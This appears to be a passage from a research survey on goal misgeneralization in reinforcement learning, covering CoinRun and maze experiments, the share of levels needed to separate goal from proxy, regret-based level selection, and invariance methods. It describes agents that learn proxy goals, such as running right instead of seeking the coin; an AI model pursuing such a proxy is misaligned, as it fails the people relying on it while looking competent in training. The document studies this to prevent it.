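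Models that have learned a great deal before reinforcement learning may need fewer levels of any one game. *Witness* (2026) trains a model on puzzle games with fixed levels and, for four of the games, tests it on other boards with the same rules. The gains carried over to those boards, and the performance gap between the training levels and the other boards did not grow with training. *Witness* therefore varies the rules instead of adding levels.

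Work on tool-using agents has likewise moved from varying the number of levels to varying the number of environments. *Agent-World* (2026) reports that agents' average score on four tests of tool use rose from 18.4% to 38.5% as the number of synthetic training environments increased from 0 to 1,978. The gain per added environment was smaller after the first 500.

Adding environments doesn't always help. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained agents that work with both images and text on a pool of up to 200 environments. They kept the total amount of computation fixed, so each added environment left less computation for the others. As they added environments, performance fluctuated and sometimes fell. Agents trained on 30 environments, chosen to cover many abilities with little overlap or conflict, could outperform agents trained on the full pool.

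These newer curves, like the older ones, measure how well agents perform. Neither *Agent-World*, with 1,978 environments, nor Zhu and colleagues, with 200, report how many spurious correlations their environments break.

### What more levels change inside the network

The number of training levels also affects which features a network detects. Interpretability researchers examined CoinRun agents trained on 100 to 100,000 levels and proposed the *diversity hypothesis*: features that people can understand tend to arise at a given level of abstraction if and only if the training data are diverse enough at that level.

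CoinRun's generator varies the arrangement of objects. The researchers found understandable features mainly in the network layer that detected objects such as coins, buzzsaws and enemies. An agent trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorized how long each level lasted, and its features focused on irrelevant background objects.

To test the hypothesis, they trained two networks for each number of levels. Two researchers independently judged what share of eight features in each network was interpretable. The averages are below.

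| Training levels | Unseen levels solved | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

Interpretability and performance on unseen levels both improved most between 1,000 and 10,000 training levels. The evidence is only suggestive, because the interpretability ratings were subjective, the two raters often disagreed, and they could sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on. The researchers call the hypothesis highly unproven.

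Their main network, trained for about two billion steps, detected coins. It once mistook a curved yellow-brown background shape next to a wall for a coin, and its estimate of the chance of completing the level rose from 95% to 98%. Detecting coins helps even an agent that only goes right to predict reward, because a visible coin means that the right end of the level is near.

### 100,000 levels with the coin on the right

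In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right end. This was ten times as many levels as Procgen agents needed to close the generalization gap. They then tested the agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places, and it got the coin in 59.13% of them.

To estimate how often an agent would collect the coin by accident, the researchers tested a program that ignored the screen and randomly switched between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right. It got the coin in 55.50% of levels.

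The trained agent's advantage was 3.63 percentage points. Armstrong and colleagues think this could come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck. Its behaviour supports that explanation. In one level, it ran past the coin and kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was still visible behind it.

As with any correlation that the generator never breaks, a level-count curve could not have revealed the problem.

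Armstrong and colleagues got a better result with a different kind of level. Their proprietary algorithm, ACE, explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without receiving any reward there. By comparing these levels with the original ones, it produced two candidate goals, reaching the right end and getting the coin. After a person chose the coin, the agent trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins, using ACE's estimate of the reward. It then got the coin in 71.70% of the test levels, compared with 65.42% for an agent that pursued both goals without a person choosing between them.

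Ordinary training can also teach an agent to seek the coin if a small share of the training levels have it somewhere else.

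## Experiments on the share of levels that separate goal from proxy

To find out how small this share can be, Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents, varying the percentage of training levels in which the coin was in a random place. In the rest, it was at the right end as usual. Each agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, which took about 30 GPU-hours. The researchers then tested every agent on levels where the coin was in a random place.

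Dying or getting stuck counted as a lack of skill, while missing the coin and running on to the end of the level counted as pursuing the wrong goal. Agents pursued the wrong goal much less often when the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels, or about 2,000 levels. Higher percentages reduced this failure further.

A commenter on *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* by jbkjr and Langosco (2021), the first write-up of the experiment, estimated from the chart that moving 2% of the coins cut these failures to about a third. The commenter also noticed that failures of skill became more common as more coins moved, and suggested this might be because the agents had learned that running right was not enough but were not yet competent to do anything harder.

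The share of levels that penalized running right was probably below 2%, because an agent running right often hits a randomly placed coin by accident. The right-moving program that Armstrong and colleagues tested got the coin in 55.5% of their levels. If coins were as easy to hit in this experiment, α was below 1%.

An agent can touch the coin by accident, so Langosco and colleagues calculated how often this would happen if the agent treated the coin as invisible. Even agents trained with every coin at the right end touched it more often than this baseline, so the coin may have influenced them somewhat. Shah and colleagues found almost no influence, since the reward of an agent trained on default levels hardly changed when they made the coin invisible.

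### Moving the coin a short way

Shah and colleagues also repeated the CoinRun experiment with a different training algorithm and ten random seeds. They varied how far the coin could be from the right end of the level, instead of how often it was moved. For each agent, they drew the coin's position uniformly from a range ending at the right end. An agent trained with coins in the rightmost 20% of the level later collected coins anywhere in the level. Most of its training levels therefore had the coin slightly out of place, while the agents of Langosco and colleagues saw a few coins far out of place.

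Small displacements worked less well in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and the agents learned to go to the corner. The researchers then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner, and increased the region's size from 1 to 16. Larger regions improved performance on mazes with the cheese in a random place, but the agents kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large.

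A mouse that goes to the corner and then searches nearby will do well whenever the cheese is close to the corner. CoinRun may differ because its screen shows only the part of the level around the agent, so a coin 80% of the way through the level can look much like a coin anywhere else. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

Evidence against a proxy can also be rare within each episode. In Monster Gridworld, another game of Shah and colleagues, an agent earns 1 point for each apple and loses 1 when a monster catches it without a shield. Shields are useful only while there are monsters, and there are almost always monsters in the first 25 steps. Agents trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields in 200-step episodes after destroying all the monsters. Agents trained on 100-step episodes collected apples instead, almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200 steps. The 25-step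 agents had sometimes earned points for apples and never for shields, but this was too little evidence to correct them.

### How much lost reward training tolerates

Training usually stops before an agent is perfect. Abdel Sadek and colleagues model this with a tolerance, ε, and assume that training can produce any policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. They scale returns to lie between 0 and 1 in every level. In their first theorem, they prove that if α is at most ε, some policy that pursues the proxy in every level is within the tolerance.

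The proof uses a policy that pursues the proxy optimally. This policy loses no return in levels that are not disambiguating, and at most the full return of 1 in levels that are. Since a share α of training levels is disambiguating, its average loss in training is at most α, which is no more than ε. If a share β of levels is disambiguating after training, and the policy loses more than C in each of them, its average loss is more than βC. With α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, β = 0.9 and C = 0.5, the policy loses an average of at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.45 in use.

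The theorem shows that the wrong policy can be near-optimal, but not that training will find it. Some wrong policies also remain near-optimal when α exceeds ε. For example, if pursuing the proxy loses only 0.2 in each disambiguating level, the average loss is 0.2α, so with a tolerance ε of 0.02 the policy remains near-optimal until α exceeds 10%.

### Thresholds in three mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues then measured how large α has to be in three small worlds. In each one, a mouse moves through a 13 × 13 grid with randomly placed walls:

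- In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese usually lies in the top left corner, and the proxy is to go to that corner.
- In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese usually lies on a dish, and the proxy is to go to the dish.
- In Keys and Chests, the mouse earns reward for opening chests, and the proxy is to collect keys. In the original version by Langosco and colleagues, agents that had trained with few keys collected every key they could find once keys were plentiful. Some even tried to reach the keys in the on-screen inventory.

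For each world, the researchers wrote one generator for ordinary levels and another for levels that are mostly disambiguating. They mixed the two so that α ranged from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 for comparison, and tested the agents on 256 levels from the second generator.

The table shows roughly what share of levels had to separate the goal from the proxy for agents trained with domain randomization to avoid goal misgeneralization. The numbers of levels are calculated from the paper's training settings, in which each run used 256 levels at a time for 128 steps and then drew new ones.

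| World | Levels in one run | Share needed | Disambiguating levels at that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | 1.56 million | about 10% | about 156,000 |
| Cheese on a Dish | 1.56 million | about 1% | about 16,000 |
| Keys and Chests | 3.13 million | about 10% | about 313,000 |

Below these shares, the agents learned to get around the mazes but learned the wrong goal. They still did well in ordinary levels. In disambiguating levels, they went to the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use.

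These numbers are far higher than the elimination formula requires. If one level in a hundred rules out a proxy, a random sample of about 460 levels has a 99% chance of including one that does. At that share, an agent trained on Cheese in the Corner saw about 15,600 levels with the cheese outside the corner and still showed goal misgeneralization, because those levels contributed too little to the average reward.

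Abdel Sadek and colleagues contrast their 10% with the 2% that they say "prevents goal misgeneralization" in CoinRun. But Langosco and colleagues reported a great improvement at 2%, not complete prevention, so the two results may be closer than they look.

The threshold also depends on how easily the agent can detect the proxy. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent's input is a stack of grids. One grid marks the cheese's position and six identical grids mark the dish's, which was meant to make the dish the easier cue. With only one dish grid, agents trained under domain randomization were fairly robust even when α was small. Each added dish grid made them more likely to pursue the dish.

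Longer training helped only a little. When one level in a thousand separated the goal from the proxy, agents in Cheese on a Dish gradually stopped pursuing the dish as training continued past the usual 200 million steps. At lower shares, most agents still pursued the dish after 1.5 billion steps.

In another test, the researchers limited the cheese in the disambiguating levels of Cheese in the Corner to a square around the corner, and varied the size of the square. Agents trained with domain randomization scored poorly at every size when tested on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere.

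### Selecting levels by regret

A training method can look for levels in which the agent does badly, rather than accept the share that the generator produces. The usual measure is *regret*, the difference between the best possible return in a level and the return the agent gets. A mouse that goes to the corner of the maze has high regret if the cheese is in the middle and no regret if the cheese is in the corner. Selecting levels with high regret therefore gathers disambiguating levels even if no one knows what the proxy is.

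In the ideal version, an adversary always chooses the levels where the current policy has the most regret, and training looks for the policy that minimizes this maximum. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove in their second theorem that any policy within ε of this *minimax regret* solution is within ε of the best possible return on any mixture of levels, including those it meets after training. An agent that sees the whole level can in principle act optimally in every level, so the smallest achievable maximum regret is zero, and a policy within ε of that minimum has at most ε regret on any level. The guarantee holds for any α, as long as the adversary can choose from all the levels that matter.

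The guarantee is weaker if the agent can't see everything. Suppose that in some levels the cheese is behind one of two identical doors, so that even the best agent has an average regret of 0.4. The adversary can always choose those levels, and the agent gains nothing in this game by reducing its regret below 0.4 in other levels. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) calls this problem regret stagnation.

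Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried the seemingly simpler method of training on the levels with the lowest scores, but the selection filled up with mazes in which walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. In Cheese in the Corner, such mazes made up about 80% of the selected levels for most values of α, compared with about 18% of the generator's ordinary levels. The agents failed to learn even the ordinary levels. Selecting levels by regret avoids this problem, because regret is zero when no policy could have done better.

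In practice, the researchers used two existing methods that approximate the adversary. The simpler one, robust prioritized level replay, works as follows:

1. Draw new levels from the generator, let the agent play them without learning from them, and estimate its regret in each.
2. Keep the levels with the highest estimated regret in a store of 4,096 levels.
3. Train the agent on levels from the store, and update their estimates.

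The other method, ACCEL, also makes random edits to the levels it has just used for training and stores the edited versions if their estimated regret is high. In the main experiments, the edits could move walls or the mouse's starting point. They could not turn an ordinary level into a disambiguating one, but they could turn one disambiguating level into many similar ones.

This copying matters most when disambiguating levels are extremely rare. With α at 1 in 100,000, the paper's settings imply that the generator gave ACCEL about 16 such levels in an entire run on Cheese in the Corner. When ACCEL calculated regret exactly, its agents stayed robust in all three worlds at this share and every higher share the researchers tested.

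Other combinations needed a higher share. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method was robust at 1%, and some were robust at lower shares. Replay was the least robust when it estimated regret from the agent's own attempts. The extra play increased training time from about 40 to 80 minutes per run in the two cheese worlds. In Cheese on a Dish, that was a better use of computation than longer training, because at very low shares most regret-based methods did better after 200 million steps than domain randomization did after 1.5 billion.

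The researchers put the cheese in each of 122 positions in one maze and found that some otherwise robust agents failed when it was in particular positions.

ACCEL also worked with α = 0 if its edits could move the cheese to a random place. It then needed no disambiguating levels from the generator, but a person had to write an edit that moves the cheese. When the edits instead put the cheese back in the corner with probability 1 − α, ACCEL lost much of its advantage because it could no longer reliably copy the rare levels.

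### When nobody knows the best possible return

Calculating regret exactly requires knowing the best possible return in every level. In the two cheese worlds, a standard algorithm found the shortest path to the cheese. In Keys and Chests, a program compared 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and chests for each level. For most real tasks, no program exists that can calculate the best possible return.

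The alternative estimate subtracts the agent's recent average return in a level from the highest return it has ever achieved there. It failed in Keys and Chests, where the disambiguating levels have only three chests and a mouse collecting keys is unlikely to open all of them quickly by luck.

Suppose the best possible return in such a level is 2.8, the mouse's average is 1.4, and its best attempt so far earned 1.5. The real regret is 1.4, but the estimated regret is only 0.1, so the method is unlikely to keep the level. ACCEL with this estimate did worse than plain domain randomization. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that ACCEL's flexibility hurt it, because its edits moved it further toward the biased estimates.

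Experiments on a navigation task in *No Regrets* (2024) also suggest that the regret estimates are the weak part of these methods. Selecting levels by regret worked well there when the researchers could measure success rates directly and exclude unsolvable levels. *No Regrets* proposes scoring levels by learnability instead. If the agent solves a level with probability p, the level's learnability is p(1 − p), which is highest when the agent succeeds half the time.

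Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, study mazes where only a few random levels require the agent to find a key and unlock a door. In most levels, another path is open, so the agent doesn't need the key. The usual regret estimates tend to miss the rare levels that do require it, since the agent seldom gets a high return there. Mead and colleagues instead estimate regret from the agent's own predictions of future reward. If the predicted return rises during an attempt and then falls, the agent has probably missed an opportunity, and they use the size of the fall as the estimate.

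They also found that replay fails in larger mazes because random generation too rarely produces a useful level. To fix this, they trained a second network to build each level piece by piece as the agent explores it. Both changes improved performance, but the experiments tested whether agents could solve the mazes, not which of two goals they pursued.

Mead and colleagues give a level a score of zero if the agent has never solved it, because it may be unsolvable. Learnability is also zero in that case, as is the estimate based on the highest return if the only reward is for success. A mouse that always goes straight to the corner never solves a maze with the cheese off its route, so all three methods would discard the levels that could correct it. Such a level is kept only if the mouse reaches the cheese by accident at least once. This is likely in a small maze, because agents choose their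 actions partly at random during training, but it may never happen in a task that takes hundreds of correct steps.

All of these methods assume, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues do, that training can reach disambiguating levels and that the reward is correct in those levels. An incorrect reward may do more harm under regret-based selection than under domain randomization. If the reward is wrong in some unusual level, an agent that behaves as intended appears to have high regret there, and the method will keep selecting that level until the agent changes its behaviour.

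### A budget for many proxies

The shares of different kinds of level can't add up to more than 100%, however many levels a designer adds. This limits how many proxies training can discourage if each proxy needs its own levels. The arithmetic below is original to this report and uses the measured thresholds as rough guides.

If each proxy needs a separate 10% of the levels, at most 10 proxies fit. The maximum rises to 50 proxies at 2% each and 100 at 1% each. The real limits may be lower, because an agent also needs ordinary levels. In Keys and Chests, agents trained only on disambiguating levels did badly on ordinary ones. With a thousand proxies, each could have at most 0.1% of the levels, well below the share that domain randomization needed in any of the three mazes.

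This ceiling disappears if one level can rule out many proxies. Suppose the designer of the simplified coin game places the coin at a random end, independently of every other feature, in 20% of the levels. Any rule that ignores the coin will be wrong in half of those levels, so α is 10% for every such rule. This holds whether the game has ten other features or a thousand, and whether the rule follows one of them or a majority.

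Rules that use the coin but make exceptions are harder to discourage. Suppose the other features also vary independently of one another in the same 20% of levels, and always agree with the coin in the rest. A rule of going to the coin except when three features have a particular mixed pattern is wrong in one-eighth of the 20%, or 2.5% of all levels. If the exception depends on five features, the rule is wrong in about 0.6% of levels, which is below all three thresholds. A network may not learn such a rule, though, because it is more complicated than simply going to the coin.

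Regret-based selection might also raise the ceiling, because at any moment it only has to find levels where the agent's current proxy fails. Once the agent gives up that proxy, the method can move on to others. But the agent could return to an earlier proxy after the levels where that proxy fails have left the store. None of these experiments tested selection against a long list of proxies.

### One known proxy at a time

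In all these experiments, the researchers knew which proxy they were testing and designed levels to separate it from the goal. An agent that passes such a test may still rely on another feature, such as the coin's colour.

It can be hard to identify which proxy an agent has learned. Langosco and colleagues separated "go right" from "go to the wall" by building CoinRun levels where the agent could pass through the wall at the end. The agent ran straight through in all 114 attempts in which it reached the wall, so its actions fit "go right". But the part of the network that predicts future reward gave its highest estimates when the agent was touching the wall, so it had learned a different proxy from the part that chooses actions.

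Results from one experiment also don't show which proxy agents will follow in another. When Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow line and then offered them a yellow gem and a red line, the agents chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour over shape. In Brown and Young's mazes, shape usually mattered more than colour.

An agent's earlier training may also matter. Brown and Young trained 298 agents, many in two stages with a different goal object in each, and tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects. Agents continued to favour features of their first goal even when the second goal lacked them. When the two goals shared a feature, such as being red, agents came to favour it more strongly and learned much less about the second goal's new features.

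The agents in the experiments on α all started untrained and were trained on a mix of ordinary and disambiguating levels from the beginning. An agent that has already learned to follow a proxy might need a larger share of disambiguating levels to unlearn it. Brown and Young did not vary that share, so their results don't show how much larger it would have to be.

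## Experiments with several correlated features

Even when several features predict the label equally well, networks favour some over others, and experiments that make the features disagree can show which.

### Which feature wins

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained image classifiers on drawings of simple shapes. In the training images, colour, scale, shape and orientation varied together, so each predicted the label perfectly. In the test images, they no longer varied together. Suppose that in training all the small objects were in class 1, all the triangles in class 2 and all the blue objects in class 3. A network's answer for a small blue triangle then shows which feature it relies on, with 1 meaning scale, 2 shape and 3 colour.

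The researchers tested each network on all combinations of feature values and scored it separately for each feature. With three classes, a network that uses only colour scores 100% for colour and 33.3% for every other feature, because each of the others agrees with colour a third of the time.

All three types of network tested scored close to 100% for colour. One type, a convolutional network, also made some use of scale, shape and orientation, in that order. The ranking barely changed over ten random initializations. In a similar test with photographs of faces, networks relied most on ethnicity, then on gender, then on age. These three features together didn't account for the networks' accuracy on images like those in training, so the networks were probably also using a feature that nobody had labelled.

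The ranking seems to come from neural networks' general bias toward simple rules, which is how Scimeca and colleagues explain it. They looked for the smallest convolutional network that could learn each feature with less than 1% error on the training images. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600, while 273,000 were not enough for orientation.

When the experiment was repeated with colour varying at random and the other features still correlated, the networks relied on scale. Similarly, when the correlation with ethnicity was broken, the face classifiers relied on gender. Breaking the simplest correlation therefore only leads a network to use the next simplest. A designer who wants a classifier to use orientation has to break orientation's correlations with colour, scale and shape. Breaking them one at a time could take three rounds of training and testing, but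 images in which all four features disagree provide evidence against all three proxies at once.

### When the random seed decides

The ranking may have been stable because the features differed so much in complexity. When two features are about equally simple, the outcome can depend on chance. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) re-examines the maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained agents to reach a yellow line and then let them choose between a yellow gem and a red line. For the 2023 paper, researchers trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified maze and tested them in over 10 million episodes.

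In one group, 100 agents were trained identically except for the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the order of the levels. Most went to the gem when the alternative was a red line, as in the original experiment, but many went to the line when it was green. Some agents reliably chose the green line and others the gem, although both kinds navigated the maze equally well.

This happens because the network receives an image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue light, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent can find a yellow line using either the red or the green grid, and nothing in training favours one over the other. An agent that relies on the green grid will tend to miss a red line but notice a green one. The maze's background textures also affected which grid agents used, because the textures are unevenly spread over the three grids.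 With black backgrounds, the difference between red and green lines disappeared.

The experimenters started with two candidate features, colour and shape, but neither quite described what the agents had learned. Testing a single agent could also have misled them, because only one of the 512 agents trained to reach a white line preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining fully capable.

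### More spurious features, the same environments

In these experiments, the number of correlated features was small and mostly fixed. Aubin, Słowik and colleagues increased the number in three simulated problems in *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021). Each problem has five invariant features and three training environments of 10,000 examples each. The researchers shuffle the spurious features between examples in the test data, so a predictor that relies on them does badly.

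The experiments compared ordinary training with IRM and two related methods, ANDMask and IGA. ANDMask changes a weight only if the gradients from most environments would move it in the same direction. IGA penalizes differences between the gradients from different environments.

| Problem | What differs between environments | Effect of adding spurious features |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a number from its causes and effects | how noisy the variables are | none on IRM or ANDMask; IGA fails as soon as there is one |
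| Telling cows from camels | how often the background matches the animal, and the share of cows | results get worse until there are as many spurious features as invariant ones |
| Separating two classes that barely differ in their invariant features | the average of every spurious feature | all methods get worse |

In the first problem, as in the similar experiment of Arjovsky and colleagues, all the spurious features shift together, so adding features doesn't add new kinds of change. In the third problem, each spurious feature has its own random average in every environment, so each added feature gives the learner another weight to exploit. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that in this situation IRM needs one more environment than there are spurious features.

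The simulation agrees with that theorem. With five spurious features and three environments, IRM's error on the third problem was 48% to 49%, about as bad as guessing. IRM and ANDMask came close to the best possible result with about six environments. When the researchers mixed the features, so that each measurement was a weighted sum of all of them, ANDMask failed again but IRM did not.

Every method failed on the problem with cows and camels. The background measurements are a hundred times larger than the animal measurements, so a predictor needs very large weights to use the animal measurements at all. Even with five spurious features, errors ranged from 40% to 50%, although a perfect classifier exists. Ordinary training did slightly better than IRM. More environments would not necessarily have helped, because part of the difficulty is learning the right feature, not just ruling out the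 wrong ones.

### More spurious features for an agent

No published experiment appears to have increased the number of correlated features step by step for an agent in a game, though games contain many such features. In *Sonic the Hedgehog*, an agent earns reward for moving right, and the on-screen timer, clouds and background textures all change as it moves. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, found that an agent trained on 47 levels relied heavily on the timer. An agent that saw only the scoreboard could still reach the target reward in training. Covering the scoreboard during training raised the average reward on unseen levels by about 10%.

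The closest experiments to a direct test use a simpler problem, linear control. A list of numbers, such as the positions and speeds of a system's parts, describes the system's state. The agent's actions change these numbers, and its penalty depends on the squares of the state and the actions. The agent receives one set of measurements that reveals the state in the same way in every environment. It also receives *distractors*, which are weighted sums of the same state whose weights differ between environments. Within one environment, the distractors are as informative as the reliable measurements, but a policy that uses them performs poorly in a new environment.

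Song and colleagues found that the generalization gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of distractors, so four times as many distractors would double it. Adding linear layers to the policy reduced the gap. The extra layers changed which solution training found, although they didn't allow the policy to represent anything new because they were linear.

Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar (2020), in *Invariant Policy Optimization*, varied the number of distractors and the number of environments. They compared ordinary training with a version of IRM for agents that produces what they call an invariant policy. The table shows the average cost in a new environment. An agent that sees the true state has a cost of 32.1.

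| Distractors | Training environments | Ordinary training | Invariant policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 46.3 | 42.5 |
| 500 | 5 | 70.3 | 50.8 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 78.6 | 52.3 |
| 2,000 | 5 | 94.7 | 59.4 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 97.7 | 78.8 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 82.6 | 57.7 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 68.8 | 43.2 |

These results suggest that with ordinary training, the number of environments an agent needs grows about as fast as the number of distractors. Doubling the distractors from 500 to 1,000 and the environments from 5 to 10 barely changed the cost, from 70.3 to 68.8. The invariant policy needed far fewer environments. Its cost was 57.7 with 1,000 distractors and four environments, and 59.4 with 2,000 distractors and five environments, so one extra environment almost made up for 1,000 extra distractors.

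These comparisons cover a narrow range, and the distractors are less varied than their number suggests, since all of them are sums of the same 20 numbers. Each additional environment therefore supplies 20 equations. By a count like the one behind the IRM threshold, 51 environments would be enough to rule out every optimal policy that uses any of 1,000 distractors. The costs fell well before that point, which suggests that training already tends to avoid many of the policies included in a worst-case count.

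With another method, the number of distractors made almost no difference. *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained agents in only two environments, with 500, 1,000 or 10,000 distractors. The method finds pairs of situations, one from each environment, that call for the same actions both immediately and later on, and trains the network to represent them the same way. The resulting policies fell short of the best possible policy by only 0.02 to 0.03. Three other methods, including the invariant policy of Sonar and colleagues, fell short by about 25 to 33 at every number of distractors.

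The distractors in this experiment were ten times larger than the reliable measurements, which may explain why the invariant policy did so badly. The matching method also has more information than the other methods, because it uses a good agent's behaviour in both environments to decide which situations correspond. If the agent being trained has learned a proxy, matching on its own behaviour would be misleading.

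Removing features can be a useful alternative to varying them. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) studies networks that learn a reward from comparisons between pairs of behaviours, which is then used to train an agent. When the researchers removed irrelevant features from the network's input a few at a time, the agents generally did better. The exception was a simulated robot that feeds a person, because the main spurious correlation involved the distance between the spoon and its target, which the robot needs to know. The usual check, accuracy on held-out comparisons, was a poor guide to the agents' behaviour, since more accurate rewards sometimes led to worse behaviour.

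### Unseen pairs of values

Instead of adding features, an experiment can keep the same features and vary how many of their combinations appear in training. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) did this with two features at a time, such as colour and shape, in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* A network had to name both features in each image, including images with combinations that were absent from training.

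In the basic version, each feature had three values, and six of the nine pairs appeared in training. Networks trained from scratch were almost perfect on those pairs. On the other three, accuracy fell by 27% to 95% across the datasets, though for some features it fell by only 3% to 17%. These results are probably optimistic, because the researchers selected the best version of each network by its accuracy on the unseen pairs.

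More images of the same pairs hardly helped. With up to four times as much data, accuracy on unseen pairs was still 60% to 80% lower. But the correlation in this test was perfect (each colour, for example, appeared with only one shape), so the extra images were like extra CoinRun levels with the coin on the right.

Results improved when the researchers added either more pairs or more values for each feature. They describe three stages:

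- With fewer than 10% of the pairs in training, the networks did no better than chance on unseen pairs.
- With 25% to 75%, a simple classifier could read both features from the network's internal representation if it trained on all the pairs. The network itself reached 60% to 80% accuracy on unseen pairs.
- With more than 75%, accuracy on unseen pairs exceeded 90% on most datasets.

In the last stage, the network's representation was close to *linearly factored*. In a linearly factored representation, the vector for a red square is the sum of a vector for "red" and a vector for "square". This lets the network work out a pair it hasn't seen from pairs it has. For example, it can get the vector for a red circle by adding the vectors for a red square and a blue circle, then subtracting the vector for a blue square.

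Uselis and colleagues prove that with a perfectly factored representation, training on two pairs per value is enough to recognize all the other pairs, provided that the vectors for the different values are sufficiently independent. With ten colours and ten shapes, that is 20 of the 100 possible pairs. But the networks trained from scratch developed such a representation only after seeing most of the pairs, so training could have omitted few of them.

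Large pretrained models already had part of this structure. The researchers tested CLIP, which learns from images with captions, and DINOv2, which learns from images alone. With two pairs per value, the best model predicted at least one of the features with over 90% accuracy in every dataset, but none was perfect. Web data may also have gaps, since pairs such as "melted apple" are rare or missing even among the 400 million images of a widely used dataset.

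The choice of training combinations also matters. In a jumping game from *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, an obstacle can be in 26 places and the floor at 11 heights, which gives 286 combinations. Agents learned to imitate optimal behaviour on 18 of them. With the matching method and random changes to the images, they solved 87.0% of the rest when the 18 were spread widely, and 52.4% when they were close together.

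Random variation can also hide information the agent needs. In another version of the game, the agent had to jump over red obstacles but run into green ones. Randomly changing the colours during training cut the agent's success rate on unseen levels with red obstacles from 19.5% to 6.2%.

### Collecting robot data without every combination

Collecting robot data takes a lot of work because somebody has to rearrange the scene and demonstrate the task each time. *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization* (Gao, Xie and colleagues, 2024) compared several methods of choosing the scenes. The drawing shows four of these methods for two factors with four values each. A filled circle marks a combination that appears in the data.

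```
Complete     Diagonal     L            Stair

● ● ● ●      · · · ●      ● · · ·      · · · ●
● ● ● ●      · · ● ·      ● · · ·      · · ● ●
● ● ● ●      · ● · ·      ● · · ·      · ● ● ·
● ● ● ●      ● · · ·      ● ● ● ●      ● ● · ·
```

Diagonal changes every factor each time, so the factors stay perfectly correlated. L changes one factor at a time and returns it to its original value before changing the next. Stair also changes one factor at a time, but leaves it at its new value.

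| Strategy | Combinations for k factors with v values | With 5 factors and 4 values |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | v^k | 1,024 |
| Diagonal | v | 4 |
| L or Stair | 1 + k(v − 1) | 16 |

Gao and colleagues measure effort by the number of factor changes. Diagonal, L and Stair require about kv changes (20 in this example), while Complete requires on the order of v^k.

In simulation, each factor had ten values. For pairs of factors, the three strategies that require fewer changes performed nearly as well as Complete after 20 changes, while Complete needed 100. With five factors, Complete would have required at least 100,000 demonstrations. Of the other strategies, only Stair then did much better than choosing combinations at random, and only Stair clearly benefited when the researchers doubled the demonstrations from 500 to 1,000.

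The researchers then taught a real robot arm to put a fork in a container in an office kitchen. They varied the type and position of the fork, the type of container, and the height and texture of the table. Every dataset had 160 demonstrations. On new pairs of values, a robot trained with L succeeded in 59 of 90 trials if it also learned from BridgeData V2, a large collection of earlier robot demonstrations, and in 28 if it did not. A robot that learned from BridgeData V2 but saw only one arrangement of the kitchen succeeded in 22.

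The difference was larger in two new kitchens. With the earlier data, Stair succeeded in 31 of 40 trials, L in 24 and the single arrangement in 1. Without the earlier data, Stair failed every time, while L succeeded in 11 trials. These are small samples from one task, but the gap between 31 successes and 1 is unlikely to be due to chance.

The 77.5% figure therefore depended on both varied scenes and prior experience. The robot also learned by imitating people and received an image of the desired result, so it did not have to infer its goal from rewards.

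### Sixteen tasks out of 64

Diagonal, L and Stair include every value of every factor, but they leave out most pairs. *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when every pair appears. In the simulation, a robot puts one of four objects in one of four containers and then presses one of four buttons. The instruction specifies all three choices, so there are 64 tasks.

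Sixteen tasks are enough to include every pair of choices exactly once. The table shows one way to select them, with the button number in each cell.

| | Container 1 | Container 2 | Container 3 | Container 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Object 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Object 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Object 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A robot trained on 16 tasks that formed a covering array with pairwise coverage succeeded in 78.2% of its attempts at the other 48 tasks. A robot trained on all 64 tasks succeeded in 78.6% of its attempts at those tasks. When demonstrations were scarce, training on the smaller set gave better results because each task could have more demonstrations.

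Even with pairwise coverage, the robot could still learn a proxy. In the table, the object and the container together determine the button, so a robot could ignore the part of the instruction that names the button and infer it from the other two. In the 48 unseen tasks, that rule always picks the wrong button. The robot's high success rate shows that it mostly didn't learn the rule, presumably because following the instruction is simpler and training is biased toward simple rules.

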